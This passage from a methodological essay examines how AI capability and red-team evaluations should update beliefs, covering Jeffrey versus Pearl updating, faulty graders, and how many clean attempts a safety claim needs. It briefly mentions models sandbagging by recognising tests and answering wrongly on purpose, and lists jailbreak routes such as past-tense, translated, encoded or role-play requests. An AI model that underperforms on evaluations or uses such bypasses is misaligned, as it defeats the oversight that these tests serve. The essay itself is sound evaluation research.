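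The reply also applies to statistical bounds. Suppose that 90 of 100 models succeed at a task 1 per cent of the time and the other 10 cannot do it. A test of 299 attempts would clear all 10 incapable models and, on average, between four and five of the capable ones. About 31 per cent of the cleared models would then have the capability, even though the test wrongly clears a capable model only 5 per cent of the time. If only 10 of the 100 models had been capable, the figure would be about 0.5 per cent, a difference that a company ignores if it treats both clearances alike.

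*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for how strong a clean result must be before release. The formula depends on the prior odds and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who demands a success rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence has in effect judged both, perhaps without discussing either.

The Bayesian is right that the decision requires a prior, but the evaluator doesn't have to supply it. An outside reviewer may know a lot about a test but little about how common the capability is among similar models. She can report the strength of the evidence and let readers apply their own priors. A bound is also useful because people who disagree about the prior can still check the count and arithmetic behind it.

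This division of labour works only if readers know what the evaluator's words mean. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.20 that the model has the capability. If "moderate confirmation" that the model lacks it means a likelihood ratio of 3, she should move to 0.077. If it means 10, she should move to 0.024. The DeepMind reviewers did not attach ratios to their grades, so a reader who wants to use the grades in a decision has to guess the ratios.

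## Repeated tests, the order of tests and doubt about the test itself

Evaluators usually have more than one result to interpret. They rerun their suites, ask a second expert to read the transcripts, and sometimes discover later that a tool had crashed. Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method give different ways to update in each of these cases, and some philosophers have objected to Jeffrey's rule because of these differences.

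### A second "fail"

Suppose the team runs the suite again and the log again reads "fail". An evaluator who uses Jeffrey's rule asks her colleague how sure he now is of a true failure. If he repeats his 0.80, her probability for the capability stays at 0.160, because she already gives a true failure a probability of 0.80. It would stay there however many times he repeated the figure.

Under Pearl's method, the second "fail" counts as much as the first. If each log is right 80 per cent of the time and the two err independently, the probability of two "fail" entries is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a model that would truly pass and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for one that would truly fail. Applied to her original table, these figures give

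P(C | two "fails") = (0.18 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.64) / 0.484 = 0.041,

compared with 0.081 after one.

Which answer is right depends on where the second "fail" came from. If it came from a fresh run with its own chance of error, there is more evidence against a true pass and 0.041 is correct. In that case, a colleague who still says 0.80 has either ignored the second run or seen something in it that made him doubt the failure. If he had started the second run at 0.80 and treated the new log as 80 per cent reliable, he should have ended at 0.94, and Jeffrey's rule would have lowered the probability of the capability to 0.066.

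But the second "fail" may only repeat the first. The evaluator may have read it in a news story that quotes the log, or the team may have rerun a program that always gives the same output. Then the colleague is right to stay at 0.80, and the evaluator would count the same evidence twice if she applied the error rates again. Pearl's method can represent this too. She draws an arrow from the first report to the second and sets the probability that the copy matches the original to 1, and the answer stays at 0.081. In both methods she has to know whether the second report is a copy, because she can't learn this from the calculation.

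Trpin makes a similar point about Freya, the microbiologist. If she had kept looking at the same part of her sample, only her first look would have changed her probabilities, since the later ones would have given her no new evidence.

### What has to be independent

The calculation requires the errors in two honest reports on the same model to be independent once the true test state is fixed. The reports themselves are not independent in the ordinary sense. In the running example, the first log had a probability of 0.644 of reading "fail". Once it does, the probability that the second will read "fail" rises to 0.75, because a true failure has become more likely. Rodney Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, gives the example of two instruments that measure the same quantity. Their readings agree closely because both follow the true value, yet for any given value,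 knowing the error of one does not help predict the error of the other.

The first "fail" multiplies the odds of the capability by 0.35, but multiplying by 0.35 again for each further "fail" is wrong because the reports are independent given S, but not given C. A model with the capability might truly fail this particular suite, and then every accurate rerun will also report "fail". Multiplying again for the second "fail" would give an evaluator a probability of 0.030 instead of 0.041. After a third, she would be at 0.011, which is less than the 0.027 she would reach if she knew for certain that the model would truly fail. Reruns can settle what the model would do on the suite, but not whether the suite is a good proxy, so no number of them should take her below 0.027.

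Early rule-based computer systems combined evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios in this way. They assumed that the items of evidence were independent given each hypothesis, and also given that the hypothesis was false. Johnson shows that when there are more than two competing hypotheses, this assumption allows at most one item to change the probability of any particular hypothesis. An evaluator who distinguishes a true pass, a narrow failure and a clear failure therefore cannot assume that her reports are also independent given "not a narrow failure", since that covers both a pass and a clear failure. She should work with the three states directly.

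### The order of the evidence

Now suppose that the colleague is 80 per cent sure of a true failure after reading the first set of transcripts, and only 60 per cent sure after reading the second. Jeffrey's rule takes the evaluator to 0.160 and then to

0.6 × 0.027 + 0.4 × 0.692 = 0.293.

If he had said 0.60 first and 0.80 second, she would have ended at 0.160. When both figures concern the same proposition, the later one replaces the earlier one.

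According to Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?*, a classic complaint against Jeffrey's rule is that its results can depend on the order in which people learn things. The order should not affect what they conclude, so long as they learn the same things. A detective who finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and then hears her alibi should be as wary of her as one who hears the alibi first.

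Marc Lange replied in 2000 that reversing the order of the probabilities does not amount to receiving the same evidence in reverse order. Weisberg explains the reply with a jellybean in dim light. A first glance raises someone's probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. If the probability had instead gone from 0.1 to 0.9 and then down to 0.8, the person must have had a different pair of glances, with a much clearer first glance and a second that counted against red.

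The evaluator's figures work the same way. Going from 0.74 to 0.80 multiplies the odds of a true failure by 1.4, and going from 0.80 to 0.60 divides them by 2.7. If her colleague had read the same two sets of transcripts in the other order, his probability would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.52 after the second set and risen to 0.60 after the first. She would have reached 0.293 either way. He would have reported 0.60 and then 0.80 only if the transcripts had been different.

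Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that people describe an experience by how strongly it shifts their odds, whatever those odds were, instead of by the credence they end with. The order of the updates then doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by 1.4 and dividing them by 2.7 gives the same result in either order. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that Jeffrey's rule gives the same result in any order if the same learning is always represented by the same factors. These factors are the likelihood ratios used in virtual evidence, so the two methods agree about order.

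A drawback of factors is that a careless user will enter them too often. If a colleague rereads the same transcript and reports "another factor of 1.4" each time, the reports will push the evaluator towards certainty with no new evidence, whereas reporting 0.80 again does no harm. Anyone who asks experts for factors should also ask which files each factor refers to.

Sometimes the order should matter. In Weisberg's example, a driver should draw a different conclusion from a traffic light that looks red and then green than from one that looks green and then red. If a developer retrains the model between two runs, each run concerns a different true test state, and the evaluator should not pool them as if they concerned the same one.

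### Two positives and a negative

The rules also differ when test results conflict. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) describes a disease that affects 5 per cent of people. The test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 40 per cent of those who do not. How probable is the disease if three tests give two positives and one negative?

Jacobs's version of Jeffrey's rule uses the proportion of results that were positive, which is two thirds. A positive result alone would raise the probability of disease to 10.6 per cent, and a negative result alone would lower it to 0.9 per cent. Weighting these by two thirds and one third gives 7.3 per cent. Pearl's method treats all three results as having occurred and multiplies their probabilities. The probability of getting these results in a given order is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for someone with the disease and 0.4 × 0.4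 × 0.6 = 0.096 for someone without it. The probability of disease therefore falls to 4.3 per cent.

The results therefore raise the probability of disease under one rule and lower it under the other. Jacobs connects Jeffrey's rule with epidemiology, where each test is on a new person from the population, and Pearl's with the clinic, where all three tests are on one patient. He also argues informally for the higher figure. Before testing, one would expect 42.5 per cent of results to be positive, but 67 per cent were, so the disease should have become more probable.

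That argument does not work for a single patient. A share of 67 per cent is higher than expected overall, but it is too low for someone with the disease, who should test positive 90 per cent of the time. The negative result slightly outweighs the two positives because the test rarely misses the disease. With 200 positives and 100 negatives from the same patient, Pearl's method would put the probability of disease at practically zero, while the Jeffrey calculation would still give 7.3 per cent, because it uses only the proportion of positives.

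The 7.3 per cent would be correct if three people had each taken one test and we wanted the probability that one of them, picked at random without looking at the result, has the disease.

Evaluators can confuse these questions as well. Suppose that three logs, each right 80 per cent of the time, show "fail", "fail" and "pass". If they come from independent runs of one model, the pass cancels one of the fails and the probability of the capability is 0.081. If they come from three different models, each with the same prior of 0.20, the probability that a model picked at random from the three has the capability is 0.192. A reader given only a summary such as "two thirds of evaluations found no dangerous capability" cannot tell which figure to use.

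Specialists also disagree about such cases. Jacobs sent the medical problem to about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics, without saying whether the tests were on the same person, and asked them to state how they read it. Of the seventeen who replied, those in AI mostly used Pearl's method throughout. The medical statisticians mostly calculated the probability of the three results as if they came from separate people. But nobody used the matching Jeffrey update for the probability of disease, and three of the medical statisticians switched to Pearl's method for it.

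Jacobs chose his numbers to show what is wrong with switching. Learning from evidence should make that evidence less surprising. If the three results come from separate people, their probability rises from 0.312 to 0.322 after a Jeffrey update but falls to 0.308 after a Pearl update. The survey was small and informal, as Jacobs says, and some of the disagreement came from missing detail about the patient. But readers of evaluation reports often lack similar detail.

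### News that the test was faulty

So far the team has assumed its test was as reliable as it seemed. Suppose the evaluator adopts her colleague's 0.80 and reaches 0.160, and the next day an engineer tells them that a tool had crashed and would have made any model fail. The transcripts then provide no evidence about this model, and the evaluator should go back to 0.20.

Weisberg argues that Jeffrey's rule does not give her this result. Suppose that she had given such a fault a probability of 0.30 beforehand. Whether the tool crashes does not depend on what the model could do under good conditions, so the fault occurs in 30 per cent of the cases in which the model would truly pass and 30 per cent of those in which it would truly fail. Rigidity keeps these shares fixed through the update. When she then learns that the fault occurred and keeps only those cases, both groups shrink in the same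 proportion. The probability of a true failure therefore stays at 0.80, and that of the capability stays at 0.160.

The problem extends beyond this example, because any two propositions that are independent before a Jeffrey update on one of them remain independent after it. Yet once someone has relied on a test, learning that it is faulty should change their confidence in the result. In Weisberg's example, a jellybean looks red, and the lamps in the room turn out to be tinted red. Someone who notices the lamps first will not become more confident that the jellybean is red, but someone who sees the jellybean first will, and under Jeffrey's rule learning about the lamps afterwards does not lower that confidence. Lange's reply does not help here, because the experiences are the same and only their order differs.

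Weisberg also thinks that certainty doesn't help. Even if the evaluator treats only the log entry as certain, she could later learn something that undermines it, such as that she has been misreading log files all week. Weisberg assumes a strong form of holism, on which every belief based on experience depends on background beliefs that might turn out to be false. If so, there is no proposition that she can always safely treat as certain after reading a log. If she instead chooses the proposition based on what she believes at the time, the order of events matters again.

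Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule where its condition fails. He says that with a suitable set of possibilities, the rule allows later evidence to defeat earlier evidence in the normal way. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem for Jeffrey's rule, or for two rival theories of uncertain belief to which Weisberg had extended the argument. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that there is a problem. He argues that the usual rules don't cover evidence whose meaning depends on a theory, such as a theory of how the lamps affect colours, and he proposes a new rule that does.

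Wagner's reply holds in the evaluator's case. A model that would truly pass can only get a "fail" from a faulty test, so reading a "fail" in the log raises the probability of a fault given a true pass from 0.30 to 1. Rigidity therefore fails, and she should not have applied the rule to "true pass" and "true failure" alone. She should have included the fault among the possibilities from the start.

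That answers Weisberg's example, but only if the evaluator thinks of the fault before she updates. An outsider who receives only "80 per cent sure of a true failure" cannot add the fault afterwards. The approach also doesn't satisfy Weisberg's strict holism, because there will always be some fault that nobody listed. This seems tolerable for a capability test, because the doubts that worry evaluators are about tools, graders and time limits, which they can list, rather than about whether they have read the result correctly.

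### A variable for the soundness of the test

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows how to model doubt about the test itself. Its network has separate nodes for the hypothesis, a testable consequence of the hypothesis, the instrument's report and the instrument's reliability. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the consequence is true.

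In the running example, C, S and R already stand for the first three, and the evaluator adds a variable for whether the test is sound. Suppose that she gives soundness a probability of 0.7. A sound test records the true state, and a faulty one always reports "fail", as it would if a crashed tool blocked every attempt. Before she opens the log, the probabilities of the different ways to get a "fail" are these:

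| | Sound test | Faulty test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (would truly pass) | 0 | 0.26 × 0.3 = 0.078 | 0.078 |
| not S (would truly fail) | 0.74 × 0.7 = 0.518 | 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.222 | 0.740 |
| Total | 0.518 | 0.300 | 0.818 |

Dividing by 0.818 gives her probabilities after a "fail". The model would truly pass with probability 0.095 and truly fail with probability 0.905, so the probability of the capability is

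0.095 × 0.692 + 0.905 × 0.027 = 0.090.

Her trust in the test also falls, from 0.70 to 0.518/0.818 = 0.63, because a "fail" was certain if the test was faulty but only 74 per cent likely if it was sound.

The engineer's news now has the right effect. If she learns that the test was faulty, she keeps only the middle column. There the proportion of true passes is 0.078 to 0.222, the same as before any testing, and the probability of the capability returns to 0.20. If she learns that the test was sound, she keeps the first column and gets 0.027. She gets the same result whether she hears about the fault before or after she reads the log.

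Bovens and Hartmann first assume that the reliability of the instrument is independent of the hypothesis, and later drop the assumption. Sandbagging is a reason for evaluators to drop it too. Suppose that the test is sound for only 30 per cent of models with the capability and 80 per cent of those without it, so it is still sound for 70 per cent of models overall. A "fail" then lowers the probability of the capability only from 0.20 to 0.166. Learning that the test was faulty would then raise it to 0.47, well above the original 0.20, because in this case a fault is evidence of the capability.

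### Faults that repeated tests share

The benefit of running the test again depends on what a faulty test does. If a faulty test always reports "fail" and the second run uses the same broken set-up, the second "fail" was certain after the first and provides no evidence. The probability of the capability then stays at 0.090 and trust in the test at 0.63, however many times the team repeats the run.

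Two tests whose faults are independent give stronger evidence. A model that would truly pass fails both only if both tests are faulty, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After two fails, the probability that the model has the capability falls to 0.047. Trust in each test also recovers a little, from 0.63 to 0.68, because the second "fail" makes it more likely that the first was genuine.

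In Bovens and Hartmann's own model, an unreliable instrument gives results more like those of a coin toss. The following figures compare a faulty test that always reports "fail" with one that has a 50% chance of reporting "fail" on each run.

| Evidence | P(C) if a faulty test always reports "fail" | P(C) if a faulty test reports "fail" half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One "fail" | 0.090 | 0.066 |
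| Two "fails" from the same test | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| Two "fails" from tests with independent faults | 0.047 | 0.034 |

If a broken test gives random results, like a coin flip, repeating the same test helps. After a run of "fail" results, the test is more likely to be working, since a broken one would probably have produced a "pass" by now. Bovens and Hartmann prove that, in their model, a second positive report from the same instrument always adds some support for a hypothesis if both reports concern the same consequence of it.

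They even find cases in which two positive reports from one instrument support a hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments. Suppose that a hypothesis starts at 0.5 and that its consequence has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose also that each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a positive report 20 per cent of the time. Two positives from one instrument raise the hypothesis to 0.80, while one positive from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives, so getting both from the same instrument also shows that it is probably reliable.

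This should not encourage evaluators to rerun one test instead of building another. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to the assumption that unreliable sources behave like randomisers, and the objection applies well to capability evaluations. A missing tool, a short time limit and a grader that rejects correct answers all bias the result towards "fail" on every run. If a faulty test always produces "fail", Bovens and Hartmann's formula favours two independent tests over two runs of the same test, whatever the chance that each test is sound.

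A second team's test is only partly independent of the first if it uses new tasks but the same software, or new software but the same prompts, because a fault in the shared part can affect both results. The overlapping tasks in the Google DeepMind review create the same problem within a single suite. Before running another test, a team could list the faults that might have produced the first "fail" and choose a test that shares as few of them as possible.

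### When another "fail" raises the probability

Bovens and Hartmann's most surprising result is that when one instrument tests two different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive report can make the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first.

Suppose the evaluator uses two batches of easy tasks. Both run on the same software, which works with probability 0.7 and otherwise makes every model fail both batches. When the software works, a model without the dangerous capability fails each batch with probability 0.30, and a model with the capability fails each with probability 0.05. In that case, the results on the two batches are independent given whether the model has the capability.

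After a "fail" on the first batch, the probability of the capability drops from 0.20 to 0.14. After a "fail" on the second, it rises to 0.17. Meanwhile, her trust in the software falls from 0.70 to 0.37 and then to 0.14. Even an incapable model should have passed at least one of the two batches, so two failures mostly indicate a fault in the software and cancel most of the evidence that the first failure seemed to provide.

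One way to find out whether the test is sound is to run the suite on a model known to be able to pass it. In the simple example with one "fail", where the probability that the test is sound is 0.63, a "pass" from the reference model would prove the test sound and lower the probability of the capability to 0.027. A "fail" would prove the test faulty and return that probability to 0.20. Bovens and Hartmann call this calibration, and give the example of testing a dating method on artefacts that have their dates carved into them. They also warn that calibrating against a second, dubious instrument can lower confidence in both instruments if they agree on results that were implausible to begin with.

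### A clean record and a doubtful checker

Engineers have found the same effect in arguments about safety-critical software. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, consider the claim that a system will fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. Testers run the system many times, and an "oracle", which is a program or person, decides whether each output is correct. The oracle may be defective, and Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a defective oracle never notices a failure. The system's specification may also be wrong, in which case the system and the oracle are both more likely to be bad.

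In one of their examples, an expert starts with a confidence of 0.99583 in the claim. After the system completes 17,921 tests without a failure, her confidence falls to 0.66803.

This happened because she had expected some failures even from a good system. On her starting figures, a system built to a correct specification was good enough to satisfy the claim but would still fail about seven times in 17,921 tests, so its chance of passing them all was less than 1 per cent. A defective oracle would always have reported a perfect record. She had put the probability of a defective oracle at only 0.6 per cent, but the tests raised it to 47 per cent. Her confidence in the system fell too, because a defective oracle made a bad specification more likely, and a system built to a bad specification would probably fail about a third of the time.

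Favourable evidence of a second kind can also lower confidence. In another example, confidence starts at 0.8001. Successful formal verification, a mathematical check of the software against its specification, would raise it to 0.9659 on its own, and failure-free testing alone would raise it to 0.999627. Both together give 0.9671, so an expert who already had the test results would lose confidence on learning that the verification had also succeeded. This is again partly due to the model's cautious assumptions, which include that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification.

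Littlewood and Wright searched by computer for numbers that would produce these effects, and some of the numbers they found are odd, such as a near certainty that the specification is correct. They say their results don't settle whether real experts judging real systems would ever hold such beliefs. They also give more ordinary examples, in which different kinds of evidence support each other. In one, testing and verification would each leave a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and together they leave 0.045. This is a large improvement, but still about three times the 0.014 given by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

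The paradox also disappears if the claim is that the system never fails. A perfect record always supports that claim, because a system that never fails was certain to produce one. The paradox arises for claims that allow a few failures, because a record can then show fewer failures than the claim predicts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that many safety cases state their conclusion as a plain yes or no. Readers can't tell from such a conclusion whether a record with so few failures raised or lowered the writer's confidence.

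In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the corresponding clean record is one with no successes, and the oracle is the grader. Suppose a model answers 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each and gets none right. A model that knew nothing and guessed would get about ten right, and its chance of getting none is about one in 100,000. If the evaluator had put the probability that the grader marks everything wrong at one in 1,000, a faulty grader is now about 100 times as probable as guessing. The model might also be choosing wrong answers on purpose. In either case, a score of zero is no better evidence of ignorance than a score of ten, and the evaluator should read some of the answers herself before she records a "fail".

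## How much a clean result can show

A score of zero can be weak evidence even when the grader works and nobody doubts the count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Bandana Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, July 2026) calculates how weak. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model, but the same arithmetic applies when evaluators count successes at a dangerous task.

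### The likelihood ratio of zero

Suppose that a model is either unacceptable, in which case each attempt produces a harmful output with probability p_u, or acceptable, in which case the probability is a lower figure, p_s. An unacceptable model gives a harmless output with probability 1 − p_u. If the attempts are independent, it therefore gets through n of them without a harmful output with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For an acceptable model, this probability is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

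likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If an unacceptable model fails on each request with probability 0.001 and an acceptable one with probability 0.0005, their probabilities of a clean result are 0.594 and 0.771, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who starts with a probability of 0.20 that the model is unacceptable should end at 0.16 after a clean result.

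This is hard evidence, so she can give probability 1 to "no harmful outputs in 520 attempts" and still learn little, because an unacceptable model would have produced the same record more often than not. In the running example, a "fail" from a log that was right only 80 per cent of the time lowered the same starting probability from 0.20 to 0.081. An unreliable report of a test that separates good models from bad ones can be stronger evidence than a perfect record on a test that hardly separates them.

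When both rates are low, the ratio is close to e^(−d), where d is the difference between the numbers of harmful outputs to expect from the two models. Here one should expect 0.52 from the unacceptable model and 0.26 from the acceptable one, and e^(−0.26) is 0.77. To halve the odds, testers need enough attempts to make the expected numbers differ by 0.69, and to divide the odds by 10 they need a difference of 2.3. If the harm is ten times rarer, they need ten times as many attempts. Kaur gives these sample sizes for an acceptable rate that is half the unacceptable one:

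| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Clean attempts to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.001 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.0001 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.00001 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If the unacceptable rate is 1 per cent, a clean run through AdvBench divides the odds by more than 10. But if testers can make at most 100,000 attempts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is that rare, because those rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

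A clean result can also move the odds less than a statistical bound suggests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test clears a model after 299 clean attempts, because a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of producing them. Such a result would divide the odds by 20 only if an acceptable model never produced a harmful output. If an acceptable model has a harm rate of half a per cent, its chance of a clean result is only 22 per cent, and the odds fall by a factor of 4.5.

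Testers can also mistake a shortage of trials for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random at preset rates. At the three lowest rates, no tool failed in any of the experiment's 90 cells, so the model had no failures to respond to. On a graph, this would have looked exactly like the sharp drop in the model's response that the experimenters had predicted. They noticed the problem by counting the failures in each cell.

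### A clean record and a single harmful output

The same method gives the weight of a single harmful output. The probability of exactly one in n attempts is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). In the likelihood ratio the n cancels, leaving

likelihood ratio = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

The harmful output multiplies the odds by p_u / p_s, which is 2 in these examples, and the harmless ones pull them back down. With 520 attempts, the ratios are these:

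| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.974 | 1.95 |
| 0.00001 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

As the harm becomes rarer, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero, while one harmful output comes closer to doubling the odds. The two are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.00133, where a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.71 and one harmful output multiplies them by 1.41. The rate at which they are equal is approximately ln(p_u / p_s) / [2n × (1 − p_s / p_u)], so doubling the number of attempts halves it.

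Kaur correctly concludes that above the crossing rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output, but readers could easily misunderstand this. Once the unacceptable rate exceeds 0.00267, twice the crossing rate, a single harmful output is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unacceptable model should have produced more. At a rate of 0.01, an unacceptable model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts. One harmful output then divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by almost 7, and a clean result divides them by 14. Kaur writes that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single harmful output in this case, but both count in the model's favour. A clean result outweighs a harmful output that counts against the model only when the rate is between 0.00133 and 0.00267.

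A developer is also unlikely to get the factor of 14, because at these rates even an acceptable model has only a 7 per cent chance of a clean result. Two or three harmful outputs would be more typical. Two would divide the odds by 3.4, and three would divide them by 1.7.

All of this concerns how often a model produces harmful outputs. If the question is whether it can produce one at all, a single reproduced example nearly settles it. Kaur's further claim that a clean result has almost no bearing on that question, however many attempts the testers make, seems too strong. If a capable model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts and an incapable one never does, 10,000 failures with no success divide the odds that the model is capable by about 22,000. The claim holds only when the number of attempts is small compared with the average number a capable model needs for one success.

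### Detection rates

Because a harm rate depends on the testers' prompts and grader as well as on the model, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with detection rates. Write q_u for the probability that a given procedure gets a harmful output from an unacceptable model, and q_s for the probability that it gets one from an acceptable model. If the procedure finds nothing in n independent runs, the likelihood ratio is

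[(1 − q_u) / (1 − q_s)]^n.

A single run can be a whole campaign in which a red team adapts to the model's answers. If the campaign has detection rates of 0.9 and 0.1, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Kaur expresses this in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, so a factor of 9 is 3.17 bits. A benchmark with harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

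The evaluator in the running example gave the same two figures, 0.9 and 0.1, for the probability of a true pass with and without the capability. A true failure would therefore give her 3.17 bits of evidence. But her log is right only 80 per cent of the time, so it shows "pass" for 74 per cent of models with the capability and 26 per cent of those without it. If she uses these as her detection rates, a "fail" in the log gives her only 1.5 bits, slightly less than half the evidence from a true failure.

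Suppose the campaign's detection rates are 0.9 and 0.85. A campaign that finds nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, which is 0.58 bits of evidence. Five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than a single campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would. If both rates are 0.9, a campaign that finds nothing provides no evidence, however many times the team repeats it.

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful output. A rate of 90 per cent against models known to be unacceptable is not enough to show how much a result should change the odds that a new model is unacceptable. That also depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against them 10 per cent of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10, or 9. If it succeeds 85 per cent of the time, perhaps because the grader counts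 vague instructions that almost any model would give, a success multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

An attack with a low success rate can be more informative. Suppose it gets working instructions from 30 per cent of unacceptable models and never from an acceptable one. A success then proves the model is unacceptable, while a failure only multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by 0.7.

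If the grader counts borderline answers as well as clearly harmful ones, a benchmark of practical size may be able to detect a harm that would otherwise be too rare. This raises the detection rates for both acceptable and unacceptable models, so it helps only if unacceptable models give more borderline answers than acceptable ones.

I would be more careful than Kaur about multiplying campaigns. Multiplied together, five clean campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 would provide 15.85 bits of evidence and divide the odds that the model is unacceptable by 59,049. An evaluator who started with a probability of 0.20 would end at about 1 in 236,000. This is right only if each campaign has an independent chance of missing an unacceptable model. If the campaigns miss one unacceptable model in ten because it resists the team's whole approach, then when one campaign misses a model, the other four will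 too. If the results always repeat, for acceptable models as well, five campaigns provide no more evidence than one, and the evaluator's probability should fall only to 0.027.

Kaur makes a related point about models that recognise a test and deliberately underperform. If such a model sticks to one strategy, all its results together can carry no more information than its choice of strategy does.

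### What counts as one attempt

The exponent n has to be the number of independent attempts, which testers can easily overcount. If an expert sends a model 100 messages and writes each one in response to the last answer, she has run one campaign, not 100 trials. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting messages as trials.

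The choice of unit also matters outside red-teaming. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for automated evaluation, includes a check for false alarms, which found none in 20 components. This gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gives 54 trials and a limit of 5.4 per cent. The protocol bases its safety claim on the 20 and uses the 54 only as a description. This is cautious because a component that behaves well under one set of conditions is probably more likely to behave well under the next.

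For benchmark prompts written from the same template, the usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1, groups of ten have a design effect of 1.9, which is why 520 such prompts count as only 274. In groups of 25, they have a design effect of 3.4 and count as 153. With harm rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.073 for independent prompts to 0.25 for groups of ten and 0.46 for groups of 25.

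These figures are rough because the design effect measures how much correlation increases the variance of an average, not how it changes the probability of zero. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group. For the groups of ten, it gives a ratio of 0.16 instead of 0.25. The simple correction therefore exaggerates the loss here, but the loss is still large, since a clean result divides the odds by 6 instead of 14.

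Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 flagged four of 328 prompts but did not give the number of harmful responses. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The exact number can determine which way a reader should update. Suppose she wants to know whether the harm rate per response is 1 per cent or half a per cent. If she treats the responses as independent, 4 harmful ones divide the odds of the higher rate by about 240, and 20 multiply them by about 300.

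Both figures are exaggerated because responses to the same prompt are not independent. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its responses in one of the four cases. But without the count of harmful responses, the reader cannot even tell which of the two rates the evidence favours.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. *Claude 2*, Anthropic's July 2023 announcement of the model, described it as "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal red-teaming evaluation. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to half a per cent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 per cent. More common harms require fewer prompts, and about 435 per model would be enough to detect a fall from 8 to 4 per cent. To judge a claim like Anthropic's,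 a reader therefore needs the number of prompts and the number of harmful responses for each model.

### Test prompts and real requests

Even with enough independent prompts, the formula applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose one real request in 500 uses a code the testers did not think of, and the model answers half of these harmfully. Its harm rate in use is 0.001, but the testers could run a million of their own prompts without finding any of these harmful answers. Li and colleagues' correction for a different mix of tasks would not help, because the test has no results for requests in that code.

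A model that refuses every prompt in a benchmark may have learned to refuse those wordings and little else. Attackers have got past models' refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play.

Kaur tried to measure how much benchmarks differ from real use by comparing two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The two benchmarks also covered overlapping parts of a narrow range of requests, so a clean result on the second adds less evidence than it would if they were unrelated.

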